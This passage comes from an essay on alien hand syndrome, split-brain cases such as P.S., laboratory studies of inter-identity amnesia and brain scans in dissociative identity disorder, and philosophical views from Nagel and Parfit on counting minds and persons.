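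Alternatively, the hand's movement may be "released", meaning that the brain failed to suppress it. Familiar objects prompt familiar movements, as an open drawer prompts a push, and a healthy brain suppresses the ones that do not fit what the person is trying to do. Damage to the corpus callosum could prevent this suppression from crossing to the other hemisphere, in which case the hand would push the drawer even though no part of the patient wanted it shut.

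The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the hemisphere controlling the hand has a goal, that goal should persist when the situation changes, and the hand should try another way if the usual one is blocked. The hand's behaviour should also change when the reward for it changes, and the hemisphere might be able to give a reason for the behaviour if it has enough language. A released movement should start and stop with its trigger, take a form that suits the object, and continue even when it brings no benefit.

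*A new sign of callosal disconnection syndrome* (2002) describes a woman with bleeding confined to the corpus callosum who sometimes had intermanual conflict. When someone asked her to move one hand, the other carried out the order automatically. In such cases the damage released a movement, but her hands were not pursuing different goals, since the wrong hand was doing what the examiner had asked the other to do.

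Some patients can control the hand by speaking to it. The patient in *Diagonistic Apraxia* had to tell the left hand aloud what to do, and Moghib and colleagues list a woman with the frontal form who could restrain her grasping by telling her hand not to move. Speaking an instruction may simply help a patient suppress a movement, so it need not imply a second person who has to be persuaded.

### Wardrobes, drawers and pullovers

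*Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* (Tilsley, Romaiguère and colleagues, 2021) describes patient MS, a left-handed woman. When she was 48, a burst aneurysm damaged all of her corpus callosum except the front and rear ends. In the following months, her hands repeatedly came into conflict. When she opened the wardrobe with one hand to choose clothes, the other would shut it. The conflicts mostly stopped within six months and later returned only when she was tired or under stress.

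The sight of an open wardrobe would prompt someone to shut it, so a released movement easily explains this. The return of the problem with fatigue also fits, because tiredness weakens self-control. But this evidence is less decisive than it looks, because if one hemisphere normally held back a rival in the other, tiredness would weaken that restraint too.

Tilsley and colleagues also tested whether MS could transfer learning from one arm to the other. She and two other patients, MM and AM, wore goggles that shifted their view 17 degrees to the right, and learned to correct for this when reaching with the dominant arm. All three then showed the correction in the other arm, about as much as healthy people do. MM's left hand was still trying to shut doors that his right hand opened, which Tilsley and colleagues list as happening daily. So a person's hands can work against each other at home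 even though one benefits from what the other has learned. This counts against treating the hands as belonging to two entirely separate systems, though it doesn't show whether they share goals.

*Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* (Lunardelli, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) describes DA, a 47-year-old woman whose left hand shut doors and drawers as her right hand opened them. Sometimes, when she wanted a particular pullover from the closet, her left hand took a different one, even from another shelf. Taking a different pullover is better evidence of a rival goal than shutting a door, because it looks like a choice and doesn't obviously undo the right hand's action.

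Still, a hand that reached for any pullover in view would often pick the wrong one. To show a preference, the left hand would have to take the same pullover on different days, or look for it after someone had moved it. Lunardelli and colleagues report nothing like that. They tried to provoke a conflict with a series of one-handed and two-handed tasks, but never saw one. DA's hands usually worked well together, and the conflicts did not always occur in the same situations. Lunardelli and colleagues suggest that the things around her triggered the movements more than any goal did.

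### Hands that cooperate in undoing

*Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* (Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues, 2008) describes a man with Marchiafava-Bignami disease, a rare condition that destroys the insulation around nerve fibres in the corpus callosum. When an examiner asked him to do something that needed both hands, his right hand began and his left hand helped. Once they had finished, his left hand began to undo the result, and his right hand helped. The two actions kept alternating until somebody restrained him.

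This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each hand serves its own agent. If the left hand served an agent who wanted the result undone, it is strange that the left hand helped to produce it and that the right hand then helped to destroy it. Two agents who took turns controlling both arms would fit better, with each in charge until its action was complete.

But the goals of those two agents would have been very odd. The alternation occurred only with some two-handed actions, and only when the patient was following a spoken order or copying someone, not when he acted of his own accord. Someone who wanted an action undone would presumably want it undone no matter who had suggested it. It seems more likely that each finished action triggered its opposite, and that the patient could not suppress the next movement in the series. Hirayama and colleagues similarly speculate that the surviving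 part of the corpus callosum allowed the hands to cooperate, while the damaged part no longer let the hemispheres inhibit each other.

DA showed the reverse pattern, with her hands conflicting in daily life but never when an examiner gave her a task. A theory of released movements therefore has to allow for different triggers in different patients. This flexibility is a weakness, because almost any pattern of conflict could be attributed to some trigger.

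### A conflict that came and went

Patient AM was born without a corpus callosum. This rarely causes obvious disconnection effects, probably because the developing brain uses other routes between the hemispheres. AM had epilepsy, and in March 2012 he went into hospital with a prolonged seizure. His right side was weak for two weeks afterwards. A month after the seizure, when his seizures had stopped, his right hand began to act against his will every day, which neither hand had done before.

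Ridley and colleagues report that on walks, the patient's right hand would seize a corner post and hold on for minutes, and he would circle the post until it let go. He would then trap the hand in his jacket to keep walking. When he wanted to turn his car right, the hand would steer left, and his right foot sometimes stayed on the accelerator when he meant to slow down. When his left hand pulled up his trousers, his right hand pulled them down. He said the hand "played tricks" on him by taking his wallet from his back pocket and refusing to return it.

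AM's hand may have kept the wallet simply because it could not let go. This incident sounds most like the work of a rival, because taking the wallet, keeping it and resisting attempts to get it back are several steps towards one end. But the hand also held on to a corner post for several minutes, which achieved nothing, and people with the frontal form of alien hand have the same difficulty in letting go. AM interpreted the hand's grip as a refusal.

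By September 2013 the conflicts were rare, and by September 2014 AM had been free of them for six months. Ridley and colleagues scanned his brain in December 2012 and again in February 2015, as he lay with his eyes closed. They compared how activity was coordinated across 84 brain regions in AM and in 16 healthy men. In the first scan, 13 of AM's connections were significantly weaker than in the healthy men, most of them between the frontal regions of the two hemispheres or within the right hemisphere. The correlation between his left and right upper frontal regions was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.91 in the healthy men.

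None of these 13 connections was significantly weak in the second scan. The salience network, which helps the brain pick out what matters and notice errors, had also recovered, but a network in the right frontal and parietal lobes had not. Ridley and colleagues suggest that AM had regained the ability to disregard movements that objects prompted. This was one patient with no comparable scan from before the seizure, so the timing shows only that the two recoveries coincided.

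AM's case shows that a missing corpus callosum is not enough to produce conflict. The conflicts began in 2012 and ended within about two years, which a temporary failure of suppression explains with far fewer assumptions than a second agent does. A second agent would have had to either come into existence in 2012 and disappear when the conflicts ended, or have been there for decades and somehow stopped cooperating. Neither is impossible. If a subject can divide when enough connections fail, as integrated information theory implies, then perhaps a prolonged seizure could divide one for a while.

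The recovery may not have been permanent. Tilsley and colleagues tested AM again in 2018 and listed his alien hand episodes as weekly in their table. In the text they mention only significant improvement, so it is unclear whether the conflicts had returned or the weekly figure came from an older assessment.

### What P.S. spelled

In all these cases, observers know what the patient wants only from the patient's speech, and they have to guess what the other hand is trying to do. They had less need to guess with P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it had more language than any earlier split-brain patient's and could spell out answers to questions.

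In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) wanted to meet a challenge from Donald MacKay, who had argued that a split brain does not amount to a split mind until someone shows that each half assigns its own values to events and sets its own goals and priorities.

To question the right hemisphere alone, an examiner read a question aloud but replaced the important words with "blank". A projector then flashed the missing words to the left of P.S.'s gaze for 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. For example, he heard "Who blank?" and then saw "are you?" He spelled his answers with Scrabble letters from two complete alphabets, mostly using his left hand. He could not say what the flashed words were on any trial.

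He spelled his name, "Paul", and gave his girlfriend, "Liz", as his favourite girl. His favourite hobby was "car", and his favourite person was "Henry Wi Fozi", apparently a mixture of the actor Henry Winkler and his television character, Fonzie. Asked what day tomorrow was, he correctly spelled "Sunday". Asked about his mood, he spelled "good". When the same question later went to the left hemisphere, the answer was "silly".

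P.S. gave his best-known answer to the question "If you had your choice, what job would you pick?", with "job" flashed on the left. He spelled "automobile race", though he often said that he was going to be a draftsman. Shortly after the session, when someone asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, he replied, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

P.S.'s answers are weak evidence that his hemispheres wanted different careers. LeDoux and colleagues report only one spelled answer about a job, and the spoken answer came from a separate conversation with a different question. People may name a dream job when asked what they would do "if you had your choice" and a more practical one when asked how they will earn a living. Many boys with intact brains would like to race cars but expect to do something else. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere wasn't averse to cars either, since LeDoux and colleagues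 note that he often used the word "car".

They also asked P.S. to rate words. In one test he saw 16 words, on either side of his visual field, and rated each by pointing to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad". The right hemisphere's ratings were consistently closer to "bad" than the left's. About a month later he used a five-point scale to show how much he liked 16 people and things from his own life. The two hemispheres gave the same rating for 12 of them, including his parents, school, Liz and the police. Their ratings differed by more than one point only for "dope". The ratings for "drafting", the left hemisphere's choice of career, were one point apart, so the right hemisphere did not greatly dislike it.

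LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had a sense of self and its own way of judging events, planning and setting priorities, and that the right hemisphere was therefore itself conscious. The spelled answers are good evidence that the right hemisphere could understand a personal question and produce a fitting answer without a list of options. That is more than most split-brain experiments show. But P.S.'s right hand occasionally helped with the spelling. Both hemispheres could see the letters once they were on the table, so the left may have helped to finish some words without knowing the question.

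The evidence that the hemispheres had different values is much weaker. It rests mainly on the first set of ratings, and the difference had largely disappeared a month later, when both the words and the scale had changed. The right hemisphere may also have produced the difference by tending to choose higher numbers. LeDoux and colleagues report that P.S. was calm on the day the ratings agreed, and difficult and aggressive on the day they did not. They suggest that the disagreement caused anxiety. But this compares only two days, and his mood could just as well have affected the ratings.

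They also warned that P.S. was a special case. They thought that rich language might be necessary for some of the richer parts of mental life, because they saw no evidence of consciousness in right hemispheres without such language. However, their method could find such evidence only in a hemisphere that could read and spell, so it could not distinguish a right hemisphere without preferences from one that could not state them.

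### The missing combination of evidence

P.S. could state what his right hemisphere preferred, but LeDoux and colleagues do not report that his hands fought. In MS, MM, DA and AM, whose hands did fight, nobody obtained a separate statement from the hemisphere controlling the interfering hand. The evidence for a rival goal would be much stronger if a patient's left hand kept shutting the wardrobe and spelled out why when the experimenter questioned the right hemisphere alone.

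None of these reports describes a test with rewards either. Such a test could be fairly simple in a patient whose corpus callosum is completely cut and whose hands often conflict. An examiner would flash the right hemisphere a message about whether leaving a box open or shut would earn a reward on that trial, then ask the patient to open the box with the right hand. If the left hand shut the box only when that earned the reward, it would be pursuing a goal. If it shut the box every time, even when that lost the reward, it would look much more like it was making a released movement. DA's case suggests a practical problem, since her conflicts never appeared during testing.

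Sperry saw ordinary behaviour in most patients within a year of surgery, which also suggests that the right hemisphere does not have lasting goals opposed to the left's. If it did, it could act on them with the left hand many times a day. Patients would keep finding their plans spoiled, and the conflict would not fade as Reuter-Lorenz and Miller describe. Even in patients with conflict, the hands cooperate most of the time.

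This is a good reason to doubt that many split-brain patients have two persistently opposed sets of goals, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have two agents. Two agents with so much in common would agree about most things, as P.S.'s second set of ratings suggests.

We can't tell from the published cases how often the two hands actually have opposing goals. Doctors write up the striking patients, and patients describe most of the conflicts from memory, in words such as "evil" that already imply an opponent. Many patients had recently had a stroke or an operation, so swelling and damage outside the corpus callosum could also have disturbed their movement. Moghib and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic criteria vary between reports and that follow-up is often short. A better study would record every patient's hands at home from the first weeks after surgery, including patients with nothing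 unusual to report.

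## Laboratory tests of memory and brain activity in dissociative identity disorder

Eve White reported no memory of what Eve Black did in the woods. Psychologists use the term inter-identity amnesia when one identity reports being unable to remember what another learned or did. If such reports are accurate, some identities cannot access what others know, and that would be one of the better reasons to count more than one subject. But it is hard to find out whether the reports are accurate.

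Patients' reports alone cannot establish amnesia between identities, because people can leave out a memory they still have. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, discuss a 31-year-old patient whom a psychologist examined both as the host and as a nine-year-old identity. The child identity claimed to know of abuse but reported no memories of the recent past, and the host reported no abuse. Either amnesia or reluctance to disclose memories could explain these reports.

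### Learning as one identity and remembering as another

Most experiments follow the same plan. The patient picks two identities, at least one of which reports no memory of what the other does. One identity learns something, the patient switches on request, and the experimenter tests the other identity. In free recall, the second identity says whatever comes to mind. In a recognition test, the experimenter mixes old items with new ones and asks which are familiar. In an interference test, which is less direct, the second identity learns similar material, and the experimenter checks whether the first identity's material interferes with it.

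Rafaële Huntjens, a psychologist at the University of Groningen, combined these methods in an earlier experiment. One identity learned a list of pleasant, neutral and trauma-related words. After a switch, a second identity, which reported amnesia for that list, learned different words from the same categories. When patients recalled words as the second identity, they included some from the first list. Two hours later, still as the second identity, they also recognised words from the first list. Another research group repeated and extended these results with different patients.

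Emotional associations also transferred between identities. In another experiment by Huntjens, one identity learned to associate neutral words with something good or bad. The words kept that emotional tone when Huntjens tested the other identity. She used a priming task, which measures how one word affects the reaction to the next.

These tests used lists of words, but patients mostly complain of amnesia for their own lives. Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues raised this objection in *Fact or Factitious?* (2012) and suggested that the amnesia might exist only for material that is personal to one identity and not to the other, and mainly between identities that hold traumatic memories and those that do not. Nineteen days later, Huntjens and colleagues published a test that used personal material.

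### A test that does not rely on the patient's word

Huntjens and colleagues adapted the concealed-information test, which was first used to detect guilt. Each patient first answered questions about things like her best friend, primary school and favourite food, once as an identity that reported a traumatic past and once as one that did not. Two weeks later, as the second identity, she memorised three new words, such as "pancakes", "painting" and "Queen". Words then appeared on a screen for 0.8 seconds each, and she had to press "yes" for the three she had memorised and "no" for all others.

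The words that called for a "no" included her own answers, the other identity's answers and irrelevant words. People hesitate before pressing "no" to a word that means something to them. If she had no access to the other identity's answers, she should have rejected them as quickly as she rejected the irrelevant words.

Eleven women with DID took part. One found switching on demand too strenuous and another did not report amnesia for the details in question, which left nine. On average, these nine took 26 milliseconds longer to reject the other identity's answers than to reject filler words, and only 4 milliseconds less than to reject their own answers. They had rated the other identity's answers as about as irrelevant to them as the filler words. In a control group, 27 women for whom the "other identity" words were also filler rejected them as fast as the other filler words.

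So information about one identity's life affected the other's responses. It is less clear whether the patients knew this. Huntjens and colleagues also asked 23 amateur actresses to invent two identities and, during the test, to hide any recognition of the other identity's answers. The actresses slowed by 26 milliseconds too. The test therefore cannot distinguish a patient who sincerely believes that she doesn't know the answers from one who knows them and is trying to hide it.

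The study cannot rule out unconscious memory either. Huntjens and colleagues argue that unconscious memory should have made the other identity's answers feel somewhat familiar, which would have raised the patients' ratings of them. The ratings were higher, at 3.7 on a nine-point scale compared with 2.6 for irrelevant words. The difference was not statistically significant, but with nine patients only a large difference would have been. The small sample also weakened the test's benchmark, which was how much the patients slowed for their own answers. They slowed by 30 milliseconds compared with filler words, about as much as the control group did, but this was not significant either.

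### Remembering what another identity did

In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (2021), Marsh, Dorahy, Huntjens and colleagues tested memory for events instead of facts. In their first experiment, 12 patients from a hospital programme in Australia listened to a story in each of two identities. They repeated every sentence in the first person ("I am in my house") so that the story would feel like their own experience. In the second experiment, 14 patients carried out a different set of small tasks in each identity. One set included leaving a mobile phone beside a pot plant and drawing coloured shapes, and the other included filling cups with water and folding a paper pointer.

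The researchers then tested the identity that had gone first. They compared the patients with actors who pretended to have DID, with people who had received both stories and both sets of tasks, and with people who had received only the first of each. This last group had not received the second story or tasks, so its scores show what complete amnesia for them would look like.

| Average share remembered | Patients with DID | Actors | Received first set only | Received both sets |
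|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story, recalled | 20% | 39% | 53% | 42% |
| Second story, recalled | 8% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| First story, recognised | 67% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Second story, recognised | 35% | 1% | 2% | 88% |
| First tasks, recalled | 29% | 42% | 67% | 68% |
| Second tasks, recalled | 13% | 0% | 3% | 77% |
| First tasks, recognised | 79% | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Second tasks, recognised | 38% | 3% | 10% | 95% |

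The patients recognised more than a third of what had happened to the other identity. They accepted at most 4% of the false sentences, so a tendency to say "yes" does not explain this result. But they recognised only about half as much as they did of the tested identity's own experiences, so the transfer was far from complete. Their recall was poor even for the tested identity's own experiences, which suggests that some of the forgetting had nothing to do with switching.

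The averages may also hide large differences between patients. In *Correction*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2026) changed the standard deviation for recognition of the second story from 18 to 36 percentage points. With an average of 35% and a spread that wide, some patients probably recognised most of the other identity's story and others almost none of it. A general claim that memories do or do not cross between identities could therefore be wrong about many of the twelve patients.

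Marsh and colleagues argue that the patients were not feigning, because the actors, who were feigning, claimed to recognise almost nothing. This is reasonable evidence against crude pretence, but the actors had a reason to overdo it. They were told to convince a researcher that they had amnesia, and the most convincing one would win a shopping voucher. Someone with a subtler idea of how amnesia works might admit to recognising a third of the sentences. The actors' success also depended on the test. Anyone can choose to press "no" to a sentence, but hiding a delay of 26 milliseconds is much harder, as the Dutch actresses found.

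Marsh and colleagues mention the suggestion that DID may be simulated, citing Boysen and VanBergen's *Simulation of multiple personalities* (2014), a review of research comparing diagnosed and simulated DID. They propose a different explanation, in which the patients can be both sincere and mistaken.

### Sincere reports of amnesia

According to this explanation, which Huntjens proposed earlier, the problem is what patients believe about their memory. People usually judge whether they are likely to know something before they search their memory for it. A patient who is convinced that an event belongs to another identity may never search. Or the memory may come to mind, but she attributes it to the other identity and doesn't count it as something she remembers.

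Someone who last spoke French at school may honestly say that he has forgotten all of it and still recognise half the words on a menu. A similar mistaken belief about their own memory would explain why the patients did worse at free recall, which requires a search, than at recognition, where the experimenter supplies the answer. But everyone else does worse at recall too, so the pattern is not very strong support. As a better test, Marsh and colleagues propose measuring how firmly patients hold these beliefs. Firmer beliefs should go with worse free recall but make no difference to indirect measures such as reaction times.

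Bachrach and Huntjens (2025) suggest in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* that fear maintains the beliefs. Patients may expect to lose control or "go crazy" if they remember, or may think it better to forget painful events. They say that twenty years of research has found transfer for neutral, personal and trauma-related information. They also cite a finding that, although people with DID say they have an unclear sense of who they are, indirect tests found no difference in how they organise what they know about themselves.

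These experiments count against the idea that each identity is a separate mind with memories the others cannot reach, and so remove one argument for counting several subjects. But they don't establish that there is only one subject. Two subjects in one brain could draw on the same store of memories, just as two flatmates can read the same diary without becoming one person.

The amnesia can still matter in practice even if the memory exists. The woman who phoned her lawyer on Monday to sell her flat and on Thursday to forbid the sale might be able to pick out her Monday instructions from a list. She could still be sincere when she says on Thursday that she never gave them, and she would make Thursday's decision without taking them into account. (How much a court should make of such amnesia is a separate matter.)

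### Brain scans of patients and simulators

Reinders and colleagues tested whether a healthy person who acts out two identities shows the same changes in brain and body as a patient who switches between identities. They used positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that can measure blood flow in different parts of the brain.

Eleven women with DID listened to two-minute recordings, some about a neutral memory and some about a traumatic one. They heard both kinds while in a neutral identity, which did not regard the traumatic memory as its own, and while in a trauma-related identity, which did. The researchers also measured heart rate and blood pressure and asked about emotions and bodily sensations. Eighteen healthy women then went through the same procedure while playing the two roles, using the most painful memory of their own lives in place of a traumatic one.

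In the patients, the trauma-related identity showed more activity in regions deep in the brain. These included the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and the caudate nucleus, which Reinders and colleagues connect with automatic reactions under stress. The neutral identity showed more activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The simulators only partly reproduced this pattern, and their heart rate and blood pressure responded differently from the patients'.

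Some of these differences are less secure than others. The most relevant comparison is whether changing identity altered the response to the traumatic recording more in patients than in simulators. For heart rate, the probability of a difference at least that large occurring by chance was 3.6% against one group of simulators and 2.3% against the other. Either would normally count as significant, but the researchers ran so many tests that they set a stricter limit of 0.83%, and neither result met it. The difference in reported bodily sensations did meet the limit, but the study was meant to go beyond what patients report.

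The choice of brain regions also favoured finding a difference. Reinders and colleagues reused patients' scans they had already analysed, and gave priority to regions that had stood out in that analysis. A region that stands out in one group partly by chance will tend to differ between that group and another.

### Practice, motivation and fantasy

The simulators had at least two weeks to practise, with detailed instructions for each role and coaching by phone from a researcher. The researchers excluded one candidate who felt unable to play the parts, and they describe the rest as highly motivated. They checked the performances largely by asking the women whether they had been in the intended state. Therapists asked their patients similar questions.

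Two weeks is still very little compared with the patients' experience. All of them had reached the stage of treatment at which therapists work on traumatic memories, and all could switch on demand. Huntjens's patients, for comparison, had been in treatment for DID for almost nine years on average. Reinders and colleagues reply that the view they are criticising implies that a few suggestions should be enough to produce the symptoms. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks DID is easy to create, but a role could be easy to adopt while its effects on the heart and brain take years to develop.

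The researchers tested the role of fantasy proneness, a tendency towards vivid and absorbing fantasy, by dividing the simulators into ten women who scored high on a questionnaire and eight who scored low. If DID came from fantasy, the high scorers should have been better at imitating it, but the low scorers' brain activity was closer to the patients'. This result fits poorly with a fantasy-based theory, though the groups were very small and the researchers lost one high scorer's scans.

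They also had no fantasy scores for the patients in the scanner. A separate sample of 42 people with DID averaged 9.8, which Reinders and colleagues regard as close to normal. But scores in that sample varied so much that many of the 42 were probably above 10, the study's cut-off for a high score.

The comparison lacks a group of people who have been through trauma but do not have DID. The simulators reported almost no trauma. A woman reliving an assault may differ from a woman recalling the worst memory of an otherwise fortunate life, whether or not either has several identities. Without this group, it is hard to know how much of the difference, if any, has to do with DID. The group is even more important because Reinders and colleagues themselves describe DID as a severe form of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

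Even a reliable difference between identities would not show that there were two subjects. A widow's pulse will be faster when she thinks about her husband's death than when she thinks about the shopping, but she is one subject throughout. Reinders and colleagues interpret their results in a somewhat similar way. They note that the neutral identity's brain activity overlaps with that of healthy people who are suppressing an unwanted memory, and that the trauma-related identity's resembles that of healthy people who let the memory come. A single subject can do both, so although the researchers favour a theory in which each identity has its own first-person point of view, the scans are also consistent with there being only one subject.

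Bachrach and Huntjens are also sceptical of later claims to have found a biological marker for amnesia in DID. The researchers measured amnesia by questionnaire, not with a memory test, and it was unclear whether the marker was specific to DID. A review of 33 articles on patients with dissociative symptoms could not trace the symptoms to a few distinctive brain regions. Bachrach and Huntjens add that amnesia that comes and goes seems incompatible with a permanent structural abnormality in the brain. This last point is weaker, because a permanent scar in the brain can cause epileptic seizures that come and go.

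### Trauma or suggestion

Reinders and colleagues concluded from their scans that DID does not have a sociocultural origin, which goes well beyond what they tested. If healthy women cannot imitate the patients after a few weeks, the patients' condition is probably more than a brief performance, but that doesn't show how they developed it.

According to the trauma account, chronic abuse or neglect in early childhood prevents a child from integrating her experiences into one sense of self, particularly if she has an inherited tendency to dissociate and depends on the people who hurt her. In one version of this account, the theory of structural dissociation, the personality divides into parts. Some parts remain stuck in the traumatic memories and in reactions such as fight or flight, while others manage work and family life and know nothing of the trauma.

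According to the sociocognitive account, patients come to believe that they consist of several people because films, books, websites and therapists offer this as an explanation for real distress. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos, whom Reinders and colleagues quote, thought that a patient needed only a few rules to take on the role: she had to behave as though several people shared her body, act as though the one speaking was unaware of the others, and become another of them when the therapist gave a signal. He expected the classic symptoms to follow without further teaching.

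In *Dissociative identity disorder: validity and use in the criminal justice system*, the psychiatrist Joel Paris (2019) makes the bluntest case that suggestion produces the disorder. His main example is Shirley Mason, the patient behind the 1973 bestseller *Sybil*. According to Paris, Mason showed no dissociative symptoms in years of treatment until her psychiatrist encouraged her to explore multiple personalities. Transcripts of their sessions show that the psychiatrist imposed the story, including childhood abuse that Paris says never happened. The book set off a wave of diagnoses, most of them in a few specialist American clinics.

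Sybil's case shows that a therapist can produce the outward form of the disorder in at least one patient. Reinders and colleagues, on the trauma side, acknowledge that treatment has created false cases and that some patients imitate DID, but they point out that genuine cases could also exist. They add that nobody has shown that suggestion can create the whole condition and sustain it for years. One famous fraud is far from enough to support Paris's claim that identities appear only in coached patients or in defendants looking for an excuse.

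The rise in diagnoses to 20,000 by 1990 is hard to explain by trauma alone, since child abuse presumably did not increase several hundredfold. Better recognition could account for some of the rise, but the concentration of diagnoses in a few clinics suggests that clinicians' expectations also mattered. Paris calls DID a medical fad and expects it to fade. His count of articles only partly fits this view. The number rose from 39 in the 1970s to 391 in the 1990s and fell to 179 in the 2000s, but 197 appeared between 2010 and 2018.

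The weakest part of the trauma account is the evidence for the trauma itself. Kabene and colleagues cite a figure that 60% of female patients have causes related to sexual abuse, but such figures usually depend on what adults say about their childhood, often after years of therapy. Paris objects that suggestion can create false memories, and that people with PTSD usually remember their trauma all too well. Reinders and colleagues concede that childhood trauma is very difficult to prove independently in adulthood. A prospective study could avoid this problem by following children from the time their abuse is recorded to see who develops DID, but Bachrach and Huntjens report that nobody has yet done one.

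Recent clinical papers often treat the matter as settled anyway. *Electroconvulsive therapy in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder and depression* states that the evidence consistently supports the trauma model, and *The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent* calls it the most widely accepted model. Each paper reports a single case, so they show what clinicians believe but do not test whether it is true.

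### Doubts about the diagnosis itself

Paris goes further than most supporters of the sociocognitive account and doubts that DID is a valid diagnosis. He accepts that people dissociate, that the tendency is partly heritable and that these patients have some kind of mental disorder, but he rejects the idea that a personality can split into parts that exist independently. Kabene and colleagues cite a 1999 survey of American psychiatrists in which only 21% thought there was evidence for the scientific validity of DID.

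Paris argues that there is no independent standard for checking the diagnostic interviews. Marsh and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. When they gave such an interview to four of their actors, all four met the criteria for DID. An interview that relies on self-report can do little about false reports, but as he himself notes, the same is true of most psychiatric diagnoses.

He also dismisses the brain scans, arguing that the samples are small and that almost any variation in thought or behaviour goes with some change in the brain. (He describes Reinders's PET study as functional MRI.) The general point is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Reinders and colleagues, who found a change that simulators failed to reproduce. A critic has to explain why they failed. Trauma without separate identities is one possible explanation, and Paris could accept it more easily than most, because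 he thinks adverse experiences can worsen an inborn tendency to dissociate.

### Where the two accounts now overlap

The trauma and sociocognitive accounts of the disorder have moved closer together. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place*, an interview study of psychiatric in-patients, describes a trauma account that allows for the influence of family and culture, and a sociocognitive account that accepts trauma as a possible contributor but not as a direct cause. The memory experiments fit either of these more moderate accounts. They are evidence against the theory of structural dissociation, which requires memories to be sealed off between identities, but they don't rule out that abuse could leave someone afraid of her memories and convinced that they belong to somebody else.

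Bachrach and Huntjens favour a third account that borrows from both. It holds that everyone has "modes", temporary states of feeling, thinking and behaving, such as a vulnerable or self-critical one. On this account, people with DID shift between modes more abruptly and, because they avoid anything connected with the trauma, come to regard the modes as separate identities with separate memories. Therapists who use this model acknowledge the patient's experience but avoid treating the identities as different people.

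The new evidence for this approach comes from treatment, and it is thin. In a study by Huntjens and colleagues that was still in preparation in 2025, six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for DID after therapy based on modes. All five patients in a study of another treatment, adapted from therapy for emotional disorders, also lost the diagnosis. In much larger studies, older therapy based on the trauma account has produced small improvements in dissociative symptoms at best. But neither new study had a comparison group, and Huntjens helped develop the approach she was testing.

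The identities seem to fade when therapists stop treating them as separate, but the sociocognitive account itself gives a reason for caution about concluding that they were a matter of belief all along. If patients adjust what they report to suit a therapist who expects identities, they may do the same for a therapist who expects modes.

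## Philosophical arguments about how many persons there are

Philosophers who accept the same experimental findings still disagree about how many persons there are, because they disagree about what makes someone one person. The dispute predates split-brain surgery. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, as cutting a worm in half makes two worms. The psychologist William McDougall was so sure it would not that he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever fell incurably ill, though the operation never took place.

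### Nagel's doubt that there is a number

The first philosophical article devoted to split-brain patients was by Nagel (1971), *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*. He went through the possible ways of counting a patient's minds and found a problem with each. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, a set of lecture notes, summarises them roughly like this:

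- The patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and what the right hemisphere does is not the work of a mind. But if the left hemisphere stopped working, nobody would conclude that the patient no longer had a mind.
- The patient has two minds, only one of which can talk. But then it is puzzling that the hemispheres work together so well in everyday life.
- The patient has one badly integrated mind spread over both hemispheres. But this mind could attend to two unconnected tasks at once, and it is hard to see what it would be like to have it.
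- The patient has one mind in ordinary life, which splits in two during experiments. But the experimenter does nothing to the patient's brain that could split it.

Nagel concluded that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds. He thought our ordinary idea of a mind as something we can count may not apply to a brain that is both so divided and so connected. If being a person depends on having a mind, there may be no definite number of persons either.

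Nagel's objection to the view that split-brain patients have two minds is probably his weakest, since two minds with so much in common would rarely conflict. His objection to one badly integrated mind is also inconclusive, since a kind of experience may exist even if we can't imagine it. Nagel showed that each way of counting minds faces a difficulty, but one of them could still be correct.

### Parfit on what matters

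Derek Parfit thought that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, but that the number of persons is much less important than it seems. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), he imagines a patient looking at the middle of a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. When asked on the screen how many colours he can see, the patient writes "Only one" with both hands. When asked which colour, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit says that the patient sees both colours, but in separate streams, each without awareness of the other. The example is simplified, and few split-brain patients could write answers using the right hemisphere.

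Parfit uses the split-brain case against what he calls the Ego Theory, which holds that someone's experiences belong together because a single subject has them all. In his example, a patient is aware of seeing red and moving one hand, and separately aware of seeing blue and moving the other. If experiences were joined by belonging to the same person, all of these would be joined. A defender of the Ego Theory could say that this one person contains two subjects, but Parfit thinks such subjects explain nothing that the two states of awareness don't already explain.

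Parfit prefers the Bundle Theory, on which a person's life is a series of thoughts and sensations held together by causal links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it. We can still call the split-brain patient one person, but Parfit regards this as a fact about language, and says that in a sense the number of persons is none. He compares persons to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later several people start one with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this has nothing left to discover about whether it is the same club.

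Parfit concludes from the same view that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of your brain into two different bodies, and both people wake up and live separate lives. He says that neither person would be you, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, what matters is the psychological connection between you and whoever wakes up.

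Parfit does not discuss DID in that essay, but his approach would replace the question of how many persons there are with the question of how closely the identities are connected. In Marsh and colleagues' experiments, some memories passed between identities and others did not. On the Bundle Theory, those identities are loosely connected, and there may be no further fact about whether they are the same person. This view describes the findings well, but it is less helpful to the lawyer with conflicting instructions about selling a flat, who must either sell it or not.

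### Bayne's single, switching stream

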